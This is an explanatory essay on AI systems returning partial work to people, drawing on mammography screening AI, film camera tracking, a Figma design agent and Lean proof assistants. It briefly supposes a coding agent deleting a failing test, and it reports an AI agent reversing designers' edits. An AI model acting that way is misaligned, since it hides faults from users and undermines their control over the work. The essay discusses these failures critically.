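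Without these readings, the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the AI group's 154,891 tagged scans would have been missed. Radiologists read about 7,700 scans for each cancer they found. With two readings per scan at 39 seconds each, that is roughly 168 hours of work per cancer. In the earlier example of Chow's rule, the least productive returns prevented one error for every 50 cases. The decision is much harder here because preventing one error takes far more cases, and each error does far more harm. A woman whose cancer was missed would receive an all-clear and have no reason to see a doctor until she noticed symptoms.

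AITIC tested a similar arrangement on 31,301 women in Córdoba between 2022 and 2024. Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical, cleared the low-risk scans, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every scan also went through ordinary double reading, so the researchers could compare the two strategies without leaving any woman's scan unread. The AI strategy missed 11 cancers. In 10 of these cases, only one of the two ordinary readers had spotted the cancer, which suggests that these cancers were hard to see. ScreenPoint says that radiologists missed 54 cancers without AI. That would put the AI strategy 43 cancers ahead, but the published detection rates imply a difference of about 31.

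Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that in AITIC, cancer detections and recalls both rose for conventional mammograms but stayed stable for tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast. Comparing two readings of the same scan cannot reveal a cancer that both missed, so data on interval cancers are essential here too.

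No radiologist will look at the scans that Vara's newly certified mode clears, which goes further than either study did. The mode covers only organized screening, not women with symptoms. Constantin notes that the company's main study tested a different mode, and in PRAIM radiologists read every scan.

The savings depend heavily on the mix of cases. Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, but hospital chest X-rays often show disease. AuntMinnie reported that in a 2023 Danish study, ChestLink cleared 28% of the chest X-rays that radiologists considered normal, which was only 7.8% of all the X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a larger British evaluation, in which ChestLink reported 9,821 X-rays as normal. Clinicians had noted an abnormality in 426 cases where the software found none. Of these, 15 were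 clinically significant, or about one for every 650 X-rays reported as normal.

These products achieve low error rates by clearing few cases. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which systems caught more than 99% of abnormal X-rays but recognized only 28% to 67% of the normal ones. A correct reading may also be incomplete. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, but a system given only the image can't identify such patients. Autonomous reporting is currently illegal in Britain because the rules require a human to sign off every report.

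Once radiologists stop reading the cleared scans, hospitals also lose their usual way of finding errors, which is comparing one reading with another. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists check a random sample. This would work for common errors but not for rare ones. At PRAIM's rate of one known cancer in 5,800 tagged scans, a sample of 1,000 would have about an 84% chance of containing none. Programmes would have to wait for interval cancers, which can take two years to appear. Nash and colleagues also worry that radiologists who see mostly abnormal scans may become worse at recognizing normal ones.

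A threshold that was safe in testing may stop being safe in use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 past scans, where it caught more cancers than the first radiologist. When researchers then ran the system at 12 British sites without letting it affect care, they had to reset its thresholds because the new scans differed too much from the old ones. Vara's thresholds carried over better. The company had set them on past data to tag 60% of scans as normal, and in PRAIM they tagged 57%. That similarity is reassuring about workload, but it doesn't guarantee that the right scans were tagged as normal.

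### What the marks and scores add

The trials compare whole workflows, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from what the AI sends along with a scan. MASAI both sent most scans to one radiologist instead of two and showed radiologists the AI's marks. The reduction in readings clearly comes from using the AI's scores to assign scans. The extra cancers detected could come from the marks, from closer attention to high-risk scans, or from both.

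In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, the radiologists did not see the AI's results. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that replacing one of the two radiologists with AI led to 4% more detected cancers and 4% fewer recalls. MASAI's increase in detected cancers was 29%, but the two studies also differed in how they combined the AI with the radiologists, so the gap does not measure how much the AI's marks helped radiologists.

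AITIC comes closer. Under its AI strategy, a cleared scan could not lead to a recall or a diagnosis, so all the extra cancers must have come from the scans that radiologists read with AI support. When radiologists read the same scans twice without that support, they found fewer cancers. But the support included more than marks, because radiologists could also know that the low-risk scans had been removed and that each remaining scan was therefore up to 2.7 times as likely to contain a cancer as an average one. That knowledge alone could make them more suspicious. Recalls rose by about as much as detected cancers, as they might if radiologists were more suspicious.

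A cleaner experiment would give radiologists the same scans and randomly hide the marks on half of them. PRAIM has a similar comparison for its most suspicious scans, because the software recorded the radiologist's opinion before and after each warning, and the warnings clearly helped. Vara sent them only where its AI was confident, which fits Giacchetta and colleagues' rule that a system should show information only when it is likely to reduce a person's errors. PRAIM has no such evidence for the uncertain scans, because the software gave radiologists no suggestions on them. Marks on those scans would more often be wrong, and experiments show that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists.

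Partial work by the AI also can't save radiologists much time. Radiologists in PRAIM took a median of 30 seconds to read a scan that had neither a tag nor a warning, so anything the AI added would speed them up only if they could understand it almost instantly. On scans that triggered the safety net, they took 99 seconds. Those scans were probably harder, but the second look, which found the 204 cancers, also takes time.

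## Returning work that can be edited: camera tracking in film

Partial work can save a radiologist only seconds per scan, but working out how a film camera moved during one difficult shot can take an artist weeks. Artists have finished and corrected automatic attempts at this for about 25 years, so it is a good test of the second premise, that a system's partial work saves people effort.

Filmmakers need matchmoving whenever they add computer graphics to footage from a moving camera. If a digital dinosaur is to stand in a real street, the virtual camera that films it has to move exactly as the real one did, or the dinosaur will slide across the pavement. Stoddart (2002), in *Computer Vision in the Post Production Industry*, describes how artists first did this by hand. They lined up the two cameras at a few key frames and had the computer fill in the frames between. That worked for smooth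 crane or rail movements, but it was extremely difficult for handheld shots. The match also has to be close enough that a discerning viewer in a cinema doesn't see anything slip.

### How software recovers a camera's path

When a camera moves sideways, a nearby lamppost crosses the picture faster than a distant tower. This difference is called parallax. With enough points to compare, software can use it to work out both where the camera was and where the points are. The automatic method has five steps:

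1. Detect features, which are small patches that are easy to find again, such as the corner of a window.
2. Track each feature from frame to frame, which gives a list of its positions in the picture.
3. Discard tracks that are inconsistent with the others.
4. Solve for the camera's path and the position of each point in three dimensions.
5. Adjust the camera and the points jointly until they fit the tracks as closely as possible.

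The software discards bad tracks while it solves for the camera movement, usually with a method called RANSAC (random sample consensus). It picks a few tracks at random, works out the camera movement they imply and counts how many other tracks fit it. After many tries, it keeps the movement that fits the most tracks and discards the tracks that don't fit. If each try uses seven tracks, about one try in five contains only good tracks when 80% of all tracks are good, and one in 128 when only half are.

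The method assumes that the largest consistent group of tracks belongs to the static scene. If a passing bus fills most of the picture, the largest group may be on the bus, and the software will calculate how the camera moved relative to the bus.

The last step, bundle adjustment, minimizes the total

Σ ‖ *x*ᵢⱼ − π(*C*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ) ‖²

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is where feature *j* appears in frame *i*, *C*ᵢ is the camera's position, direction and lens in that frame, and *X*ⱼ is the feature's position in space. The function π calculates where the feature should appear in the frame, given *C*ᵢ and *X*ⱼ. The distance between that calculated position and *x*ᵢⱼ is the reprojection error, measured in pixels, and the sum covers every frame in which each feature is visible.

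The tracks supply far more data than the calculation needs. In a shot of 100 frames, the camera's position and direction account for 600 unknown numbers, and 80 points add 240. If each track lasts 50 frames, the tracks supply 8,000 measurements. This surplus lets the software detect bad tracks. It also means one good correction can improve the whole solution, because every track affects the camera estimate, which affects the estimated position of every point.

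Maestri tried the method on a handheld shot of a swimming pool, using the first version of a program called boujou. The software first tracked flickering reflections on the water, then switched to the pool's edges. A digital beach ball stayed in place, but the reconstructed pool was slightly too small, so Maestri had to rescale the ball. Footage alone does not determine the scale, because a scene twice as large looks identical if the camera moves twice as far.

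Tracking programs let artists inspect and change the work at each stage, though not every program offers every option:

| Stage | What an artist can inspect | What an artist can change |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and tracking | The path of each track, drawn over the footage | Delete or correct a track, add one by hand, mask out actors |
| Discarding | Which tracks remain | Delete more tracks or restore good ones |
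| Solving | The camera's path and the cloud of 3D points | Enter the focal length or the measured positions of objects |
| Joint adjustment | The error of each track and of the whole solution | Change how much a track counts, choose another lens model |

Each stage supplies the input to the next, so an artist can correct the earliest mistake and have the software redo everything after it.

Artists do the final check mostly by eye. Stoddart calls an average error below half a pixel "necessary but not sufficient". The camera may jump when a track leaves the picture, or the solution may fit tracked points near the camera but be wrong at the horizon, where the artist wants to add mountains. Artists therefore place a test object in the scene and play the shot, which usually lasts between two and 20 seconds. This makes checking much faster than in the GDPval example, where experts took 109 minutes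 to review a draft.

### Automatic tracking and "manual escape routes"

Programmers were already planning for failure in the 1990s, even in simpler trackers that followed points in the picture without recovering the camera's path. Colin Wrey, one of several programmers Seymour interviewed for *Art of Tracking Part 1*, wrote a tracker for the equipment maker Quantel. He said the company chose a fast tracker that sometimes lost its point over a perfect but very slow one. It then focused on making the tracker easy to stop and restart.

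Tracking a 30-second commercial in Flame, Discreet's visual effects system, used to take half an hour and could still fail. Benoit Sevigny made the tracker fast enough to use interactively and later added a function called Snap. With Snap, when the tracker loses a point, the artist goes back to just before the failure, takes a new reference image of the point and restarts from there. The software keeps these corrections and applies them if the artist analyses the shot again. Before Snap, artists had to track the shot in segments and stitch the results together, which was hard to do accurately.

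Sevigny also experimented with many settings for the tracking algorithm. Rich Bobo, who demonstrated the software to customers, found them fiddly because small changes could have very different effects. Sevigny eventually produced a version that usually worked without them, along with a viewer for correcting a track directly on the footage. An artist who sees a track slide off a window can tell where it should be, but would struggle to work out which settings would put it back.

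In 2001, the Oxford company 2d3 released boujou, a $10,000 program that Stoddart, who worked there, calls the first fully automatic camera tracker. Seymour reports that some studios used its name as a verb. Luc Robert, chief technology officer at the rival company REALVIZ, told Seymour that automatic trackers solved a significant fraction of shots without human help. Studios could run them on every shot at almost no extra cost. But Robert said professionals have to deliver all their shots, so the software must also let them control and guide it.

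According to Computer Graphics World's *Tools for Tracking* (2004), 2d3 emphasized boujou's automation, while REALVIZ was proudest of the manual controls in its own program, MatchMover. Jason Baker, who tracked shots at the London effects company Framestore CFC, used MatchMover when automatic tracking would be difficult, for example because of motion blur or people walking in front of the features being tracked. He also chose it when the film crew had measured the set, because those measurements were easy to enter and made the result more accurate.

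Stoddart, writing for the company with the automatic product, was frank about failure. Researchers tended to test their algorithms on empty, richly textured outdoor scenes in soft daylight, but film studios supplied shots with blue screens, burnt-out deserts, crowds, water, smoke and flashing lights. Stoddart concluded that vision algorithms never work all the time and that "manual escape routes are often needed". A typical user tracking manually would also fail on a significant percentage of shots.

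When an automatic camera tracking program fails, a handback lets the artist edit its tracks and solve again, so only the bad tracks need work. In a bare handover, the artist opens the original footage in a manual program and loses all the automatic tracks, including the good ones.

### Why experts still spent so much time

Fifteen years after boujou, Alastair Barber and colleagues studied camera tracking at Double Negative, a large London effects studio, using its records from six feature films (*Camera Tracking in Visual Effects*, 2016). Tracking took 5 to 10% of all time spent on effects, according to fxguide's *SIGGRAPH Saturday* (2016). Many shots took an experienced artist five or ten minutes per frame, but half of all tracking time went on shots that took more than 25, and the hardest took 75.4.

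At 24 frames per second, a four-second shot has 96 frames. Tracking it takes a working day at five minutes per frame, a 40-hour week at 25 minutes and about three weeks at 75.4 minutes. Because hard shots take so much of the time, better tools for repairing failed tracks could matter more than a tracker that solves a few more easy shots. If such tools saved a quarter of the time on shots above 25 minutes per frame, they would save an eighth of all tracking time.

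*VFX Pipeline Stats* (Barber, 2016) attributes the effort mainly to the variety of shots. Directors rarely consider how easy a scene will be to track, so studios receive footage shot with unusual lenses, in poor lighting or in featureless landscapes. The researchers expected fast camera movement to make shots harder, because it blurs the picture and carries features out of view. Across 939 shots, faster movement tended to mean more work, but shots with similar speeds took very different amounts of time. Barber's 2018 thesis, *Modern Approaches to Camera Tracking Within the Visual Effects Pipeline*, concludes that studios should regard tracking as problem-solving rather than purely as a calculation from images. Doug Roble, who developed tracking software at the effects company Digital Domain, told Seymour that artists there often started with one method and needed a third or fourth to finish,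 and that he considered 80% of their shots hard.

More information about the scene was among the most effective remedies. A laser scan of the set (LiDAR) gives the software real distances to match its points to, and Barber found that even actors' heights or the positions of a few markers could help. Shots with LiDAR took longer on average than shots without it, but fxguide explains that the studio collected scans and assigned its best artists when it expected a shot to be difficult. The longer times therefore don't show that LiDAR slowed the work.

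The size of the benefit is less certain. In Foundry's interview *How data analysis is improving matchmoving*, Barber says that artists work 20% faster when they have easy access to detailed set data, but he does not explain how he measured this. Scene data is still useful with newer methods. befores & afters' *More of the SIGGRAPH 2026 schedule has been published* (2026) lists a Sony Pictures Imageworks system for difficult shots that combines LiDAR with a neural network's estimates of movement.

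In Digital Production's *Matching Your Moves* (2025), Walid Ben Henda, founder of the tracking studio Vision Age VFX, says that incorrect data can waste far more time than missing data. For example, if the filmback (the size of the camera's film or sensor) is wrong, the software fits everything else to the false value, and the artist may spend hours correcting tracks that were fine.

The evidence for the second premise is indirect, because neither the Double Negative records nor these interviews compare repairing a failed track with starting over. Studios work to fixed prices and deadlines, and they have kept buying trackers that let artists edit automatic tracks. They would have little reason to do so if starting over were usually faster.

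### Three repair tools in SynthEyes

SynthEyes, a tracking program first sold in 2003 and now owned by Boris FX, has tools for reconnecting tracks, testing a solution and removing bad tracks. It calls each tracked feature a tracker.

Guide trackers, which the artist places by hand, help when a short stretch of a shot is unusable. Boris FX's *Strengths and Limitations* (2025) gives the example of an explosion or a bump that spoils several frames. The artist tells the software to skip those frames, but the camera may move so far during the gap that no automatic track continues across it. The software then can't connect the good tracks before the gap to those after it. The artist follows a few features across by hand, which usually gives the software enough information to match up many of the others. All the automatic tracking on either side remains useful.

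Held-out trackers help an artist check whether a solution is as good as its error suggests. Real lenses bend straight lines, and SynthEyes can correct for this with simple or complex models. A complex model can always fit the tracks more closely, but it may overfit, matching small tracking mistakes rather than the real lens. Boris FX's *Using Zero-Weighted Trackers as Canaries* (2026) recommends setting aside about 10% of the trackers, and at least three, so they no longer influence the solution. The software still predicts where these trackers should appear and reports how far off its predictions are.

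With invented numbers, the results for a shot might look like this:

| Lens model | Error on trackers used | Error on held-out trackers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.9 pixels | 1.0 pixels |
| More complex | 0.6 pixels | 0.7 pixels |
| Most complex | 0.4 pixels | 1.5 pixels |

Judged by the errors on the held-out trackers, the middle model is better than the most complex one. An artist who looked only at the first column of errors would choose the most complex model, which also passes Stoddart's half-pixel test. If the artist needs that model, the remedy is to add many more trackers across the picture.

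This check fails if all the trackers are on the passing bus, because the held-out ones will fit the wrong solution too. It also can't reveal errors in parts of the scene without trackers, such as an empty sky where the artist plans to add a spaceship.

Automatic clean-up finds and usually deletes suspicious trackers, such as those that last only a few frames or have large errors. Before deleting them, the artist can highlight each group of suspicious trackers on the footage and adjust the threshold for including a tracker in it. Boris FX's *Cleaning Up Trackers Quickly* warns that if the first solution is grossly wrong, the tool may delete good trackers and keep bad ones. In the bus example, the software has calculated the camera's path relative to the bus, so the trackers on the buildings have large errors. Clean-up deletes them and keeps those on the bus, which lowers the error but removes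 the evidence that could have corrected the mistake from the working solution.

SynthEyes can run clean-up automatically after the first solution, but Boris FX advises against this unless the user is expert enough to know in advance that the solution will be good. Cleaning up after a bad solution can do damage, though the artist can undo it without losing the earlier tracking. Any system that tidies its partial work before returning it runs the same risk. For example, a coding agent that has misunderstood a bug might delete the one failing test that points to the real cause.

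Machine learning has improved automatic tracking, but people still have to make these repairs. Boris FX (2025) added a learned model that estimates the movement of every pixel, which helps with blur and low contrast. Seven months later, Boris FX (2026) added another tracker, which artists guide by hand, for flat surfaces that tilt or change perspective. At Vision Age, AI sorts incoming shots by difficulty and flags missing camera data, but people still do the tracking and check every delivery. Ben Henda told Digital Production that AI might one day handle simple shots, but that complex ones would always need skilled people. His business sells this skill, so he has a financial interest in this forecast.

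### Feeding corrections back into the model

An artist can also leave the tracks alone and patch the final result. If the digital dinosaur slips a few pixels to the right halfway through the shot, moving the virtual camera slightly can bring it back into line. But a sideways movement shifts nearby objects across the picture more than distant ones, so a patch that fixes the dinosaur will make a digital tower behind it slip. Correcting the bad track and solving again fixes both objects.

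Disney Research Studios and the effects company Industrial Light & Magic applied this idea to actors' bodies. Artists need an actor's movements to add a digital costume, for example. *Synth2Track Editor for Efficient Match Animation* describes an automatic system in which one model detects landmarks on the body in each frame, a second completes the pose in 2D, and a third predicts it in 3D. The system then adjusts the 3D pose together with the camera and the ground so that the pose fits the landmarks.

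The system can fail when actors overlap or wear unusual clothes. Artists can then correct it in three ways:

- They can add landmarks that the detector missed. The detector is a series of predictors, and the artist's landmarks go into the early ones. Because the later predictors have learned which parts of the body tend to appear together, they can often find more landmarks.
- They can move or delete wrong landmarks. The second model then predicts a new pose that fits the corrections and the movement over time, which helps when something hides part of the body.
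- They can use corrected frames to train the detector further on a particular costume. This improves detection throughout the shot and in other shots with the same costume.

Suppose the system loses track of an actor's left leg behind a table for 20 frames. To patch the final animation, an artist would have to pose the hip, knee and ankle in many of those frames. With the editor, the artist might mark the knee in a few frames and have the model predict the rest.

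Whether this is faster depends on how many errors each correction removes. Suppose a shot has *N* errors, and fixing one by hand takes time *f*. Patching all of them takes *N* × *f*. If the artist feeds corrections back, each one takes an additional time *r* to run the model and check the result, but removes *k* errors on average, after subtracting any new ones. The total is (*N* / *k*) × (*f* + *r*), so feeding corrections back is faster when

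*k* > 1 + *r* / *f*

If there are 200 errors and each takes 30 seconds to fix, patching them one by one takes 100 minutes. Feeding corrections back to the model takes 37.5 minutes if each correction removes four errors and adds 15 seconds for running and checking the model. If each correction removes fewer than 1.5 errors, patching is faster.

The paper reports that the tools greatly reduce the time needed for complex shots and that several productions have used them. The mechanism is a convincing reason to expect savings, but the paper gives no timing figures, so *k* and *r* remain unknown. It also reports that the detector sometimes adds false landmarks, which lowers *k*.

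### When the system undoes people's edits

People will correct partial work only if they expect the system to respect their corrections. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found this out by accident in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, when they gave ten professional designers an AI agent they had built for Figma, a program for laying out websites and apps. The designers could watch the agent build a page step by step on the same canvas they were using. Most wanted to join in, for instance by moving an element to show the agent what they meant.

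The agent compared the canvas before and after each step but could not tell its own changes from the designer's. It sometimes reversed a designer's edit or misread the edit's purpose. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening while the agent worked and saved their ideas for the interview afterwards. Six of the ten also said other AI agents had already made them reluctant to interrupt.

The researchers then built a second agent, CLEO, which records who made each change. It revises its plan only if the designer's edit conflicts with the plan or suggests a new direction. Twelve other designers used it for 255 requests. They worked directly on the design alongside the agent during 86 of these, or about a third, and stopped it early during 18.

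The two studies were not a controlled comparison, since their participants and tasks differed, and the researchers did not measure whether working alongside CLEO improved the designs or sped up the work. The reports of people giving up after the first agent reversed their edits are still informative, because a timing study could miss this problem. Designers who don't trust the agent to keep their changes may leave errors alone or do the whole task themselves, even when a repair would have taken seconds.

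To respect an edit, an agent also has to understand how far it should apply. If a designer makes one button blue, the agent could keep that button blue, change every similar button or treat the edit as a private experiment. Son and colleagues saw some designers demonstrate a change they wanted elsewhere, some copy unfinished work to develop separately, and some complete a task that was still on the agent's list. An agent that only protects edits from being overwritten would handle the copy correctly but fail to apply the demonstrated change elsewhere.

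The designers who used CLEO were working alongside a running agent rather than taking over a case it had stopped working on. The same problem arises in a handback whenever the person corrects the work and asks the system to continue.

### What makes partial work editable

The experience of matchmovers and designers suggests six requirements for a system that returns partial work:

1. It returns the material behind its result. A camera path without its tracks can be patched, but an artist can't see which track spoiled it.
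2. People can edit things they are able to judge, such as a point on a window, rather than the algorithm's internal settings.
3. People can add facts that the system lacked, such as the measured width of a door.
4. The system preserves people's edits when it continues, and asks how widely to apply them if this is unclear.
5. It updates everything that depends on an edit, quickly enough for the person to see the effect before making the next one.
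6. People can undo each automatic step without losing earlier work.

The third and fourth requirements can conflict, because people also make mistakes. If an artist enters the wrong focal length and the software treats it as certain, good tracks will start to look bad. If the software replaces the value without telling the artist, it repeats the first Figma agent's mistake. It would do better to keep the value, point out that it is inconsistent with most of the tracks, and let the artist decide.

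Speed affects how people work as well as how long they take. SynthEyes 2026 can update some models of moving objects in the current frame while the artist adjusts them. Boris FX contrasts this with the older routine of making a change, replaying the shot and stopping to check it. This immediate updating reduces *r* in the formula above, so feeding a correction back can be worthwhile even if it removes only slightly more than one error.

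These tools help more when the parts of a problem constrain one another. Tracks in a shot are related through the camera that filmed them, and the position of an actor's knee limits where the ankle can be, so one correction can repair many errors. The fields in the lunch appointment are mostly independent, so correcting the colleague's name doesn't help a model predict the day. For such cases, an ordinary form that keeps the user's entries is enough, and a model that predicts the remaining fields again could introduce new mistakes.

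Even with good editing tools, the artist still has to find what needs editing. A tracker's error can point to a suspicious feature, and a test object can expose a slip, but neither gives a complete list of faults. At Vision Age, the artist and a supervisor both check the shot for faults, and it goes through a final inspection in a second program before it is sent to the client.

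## Returning an exact list of what remains: proof assistants

A mathematician who receives an unfinished proof in a proof assistant gets a complete list of the missing pieces, whereas a matchmover has to search a shot for faults that the software has not listed. The proof assistant has also checked the rest of the proof. The third and fourth premises, that the system reports truthfully what is unfinished and that the person can find the errors in the partial work, are therefore most likely to hold for proof assistants.

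*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer normally does the checking. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its library, mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems, and a new proof can cite any of them.

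### Goals and "sorry"

A Lean user states a theorem in a formal language and builds the proof with commands called tactics. Lean shows the goals, which are the statements that still need proof, and the facts the user may assume for each. A tactic might split the goal "*A* and *B*" into two goals, *A* and *B*. A part of Lean called the kernel checks the resulting proof step by step.

In Lean, a user who can't prove a goal yet can write "sorry" in place of the proof. Lean issues a warning but accepts the goal provisionally, so the user can work on the rest and return to it later.

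For example, the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². The first three are 1, 3 and 5, and their sum is 9, or 3². A proof by induction needs a base case, which shows that the claim holds for *n* = 0, and a step, which shows that if the claim holds for some *n*, it also holds for *n* + 1. This Lean proof has the base case finished and the step left open:

```
def sumOdd : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => sumOdd n + (2 * n + 1)

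theorem sumOdd_eq (n : Nat) : sumOdd n = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ n ih => sorry
```

The first three lines define the sum of the first *n* odd numbers. In the proof, `rfl` settles the base case by calculating that both sides equal 0. Someone who opens the file and places the cursor on "sorry" sees this goal:

```
n : Nat
ih : sumOdd n = n ^ 2
⊢ sumOdd (n + 1) = (n + 1) ^ 2
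```

The first two lines say what the person may assume, which is that *n* is a natural number and that the claim holds for *n*. The last line is what they have to prove. Adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, to *n*² gives (*n* + 1)², which completes the step. They don't have to check the base case or whether the two parts together prove the theorem, because Lean has checked both.

In the break-even condition, the effort of checking the finished part therefore falls almost to zero. The person only has to understand the open goal and prove it. Unfinished code rarely comes with this much assurance, because tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try.

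A theorem can also depend on a gap several files away. It may rely on a lemma, a smaller result used to prove it, whose own proof contains a `sorry`. Lean's warning then appears at the lemma, not at the theorem. To check for such gaps, the user can enter `#print axioms`, which lists everything the theorem assumes, directly or through other results. If there is a gap anywhere, the list includes `sorryAx`.

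### What automation returns when it fails

People who write formal proofs leave many of the smaller steps to automatic tools, and these tools differ in what they return when they fail.

Sledgehammer, a tool for the proof assistant Isabelle, returns a proof or nothing. Mathematicians call tools of this kind hammers. Sledgehammer selects library facts that look relevant to the goal, translates them for several other proving programs and runs those programs for a limited time. If one succeeds, Sledgehammer uses the facts from that proof to build a short one that Isabelle can check. If they all fail, the user learns only that and still has the original goal, so the result is a bare handover. The programs may have derived thousands of statements by then, but most are irrelevant and hard for a person to read.

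Other tactics solve part of a goal and return what remains. In the odd-number proof, a simplifier could use the definition and the assumption to turn the goal into *n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)², which is school algebra. Lean guarantees that proving the new goal would prove the old one, but not that the new goal is true. For example, a tactic could replace the goal of showing that a number is greater than 2 with the goal of showing that it is greater than 5. If the number is 4, the original goal is true but the new one is false.

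Lean's `grind` tactic can print a diagnosis when it fails to prove a goal. It assumes the opposite of the goal and looks for a contradiction, collecting the facts it derives along the way. Lean's reference manual gives an example in which a function *f* satisfies *f*(0) = 1 and the user asks `grind` to prove that *f*(1) = 1. By default, `grind` prints one line reporting that it failed. With the verbose option, it also prints the facts it collected and a set of values that fits them, *f*(0) = 1 and *f*(1) = 2. The user can see that the claim doesn't follow, because nothing determines *f*(1).

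In another example, the user assumes that *f*(*n*) = *f*(*n* + 1) for every *n* and asks for a proof that *f*(0) = 1. `grind` applies the assumption five times, reaches its limit and reports that *f*(0) to *f*(5) are all equal. It also suggests a value of 6 for each. A function that always equals 6 satisfies the assumption, so the claim can't be proved from that assumption alone. Such values are only hints, though, because `grind` may stop before it finds a fact that rules them out.

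An earlier version of Lean's manual describes `grind` as printing this diagnosis every time. A one-line default makes sense if most users respond to a failure by trying another tactic rather than reading a long diagnosis. In November 2025, Lean added an interactive mode for `grind` that lets the user control the search (Lean, 2025). Neither the diagnosis nor the interactive mode is likely to help much with problems that require thousands or millions of separate cases, such as a large Sudoku, for which Lean's manual recommends other tools.

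### Proof sketches and blueprints

These tools work on one goal at a time. To divide up a whole theorem, a mathematician or an AI system can write a proof sketch, which states the intermediate lemmas, shows how the theorem follows from them and leaves their proofs as gaps. Lean can check that the lemmas imply the theorem before anyone has proved them.

Jiang, Welleck and colleagues automated this in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022). A person or a language model wrote an informal proof, a language model turned it into an Isabelle sketch with gaps, and an automatic prover built around Sledgehammer tried to fill the gaps. The prover solved 20.9% of a set of competition problems without sketches and 39.3% with them. A problem counted as solved only if the prover filled every gap, so a sketch with nine of its ten gaps filled counted as unsolved, even though a person might have finished it quickly.

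Large Lean projects use blueprints, which describe the definitions and lemmas in ordinary mathematical language, link them to the code and show which results depend on which. Contributors can work in any order, because Lean lets them use a lemma that someone else hasn't proved yet. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, compares the mathematician to a program manager who designs the project while people around the world "fill the holes".

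AI systems now fill most of the holes. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. used AI to formalize the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. Hales calls this a "quasi-autoformalization" because people had to guide the AI whenever it got stuck. A year later, Anthropic's system took 11 days to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. For comparison, people had needed about 20 work-years to formalize the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres.

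The company Axiom gave its agents a blueprint for one of the longest proofs in mathematics, the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetry. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a complete proof of 43.1 million lines that draws on 715 papers and books. They found a problem in a published argument for one of the component theorems and proved that theorem another way. A further advantage of dividing a proof into lemmas is that a failure affects only the results that depend on it.

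The proof of a single competition problem can contain many lemmas. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists proofs that Axiom's system, AxiomProver, produced for the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate math contest. One proof took 354 minutes and contains 66 theorems. If AxiomProver had run out of time with one of these unproved, it could have handed back the other 65 along with the statement of the missing one.

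However, the number of open lemmas is a poor measure of the remaining work. Sixty-five of the lemmas might be routine and the last one as hard as the original problem. In the extreme case, a system can reduce a theorem to a single lemma that merely restates it, and Lean would accept that sketch and report one gap.

### When the missing lemma is false

Suppose that someone asks a system to prove that there are infinitely many primes, and it returns a Lean proof that is complete except for the claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every natural number *n*. The rest of the argument is valid. The formula's value increases with *n*, so if every value is prime, there is no largest prime. Lean verifies this reasoning and lists the unproved claim as the one remaining goal.

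The person tries a few values. For *n* = 0, 1, 2 and 3 the formula gives 41, 43, 47 and 53, which are all prime, and it keeps giving primes up to *n* = 39. At *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The lemma is false, so nobody can fill the gap. The theorem is still true, and Euclid proved it by a different argument more than 2,000 years ago.

This handback is entirely accurate but could still waste a week of the person's time, because the sketch leads them to attempt an impossible task instead of an easy proof. They would have been better off with a bare handover. So the second premise, that partial work saves effort, can fail even when the system reports its gaps perfectly.

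An obvious safeguard is to look for a counterexample before returning an open lemma. Here, testing the first 41 values would have been enough. In a competition listed on Reservoir, each problem gives an AI system two laws about an operation \* and asks whether one implies the other. For example, if *x* = *x* \* *y* for all *x* and *y*, then *x* = *x* \* *x*, because *y* can be *x*. The reverse is false. If *x* \* *y* = *y* on the numbers 0 and 1, then *x* = *x* \* *x* holds, but 0 \* 1 is 1 rather than 0. The system must submit either a Lean proof that the implication holds or a finite example in which it fails. A program then accepts or rejects the answer, with no partial credit.

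When a proof fails, a counterexample is useful to hand back because it saves the person from attempting a false lemma and often shows how to repair it, for instance by adding a condition that excludes the bad case. But a search that finds no counterexample proves little. It may have stopped too early, and some false implications between algebraic laws fail only in infinite examples. A system that returns an open lemma should report which cases it tested, so that the person doesn't mistake "true for *n* up to 39" for evidence about every *n*.

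### When Lean proves the wrong statement

Lean checks proofs, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3 and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers. A two-line Lean version looks right but uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, even though it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

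If a system left this statement as an open lemma, someone would probably notice the mistake while trying to prove it. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose a theorem about whole numbers accidentally requires *n* to be greater than 5 and less than 3. No number satisfies both conditions, so the theorem is trivially true and a system can prove it at once, which removes the gap from the list without revealing the error.

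A mathematician who knows Lean can usually read a short statement easily, but the definitions behind it can be very long. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond mathlib. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant ones carefully. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. A theorem whose proof still has a gap lacks this evidence.

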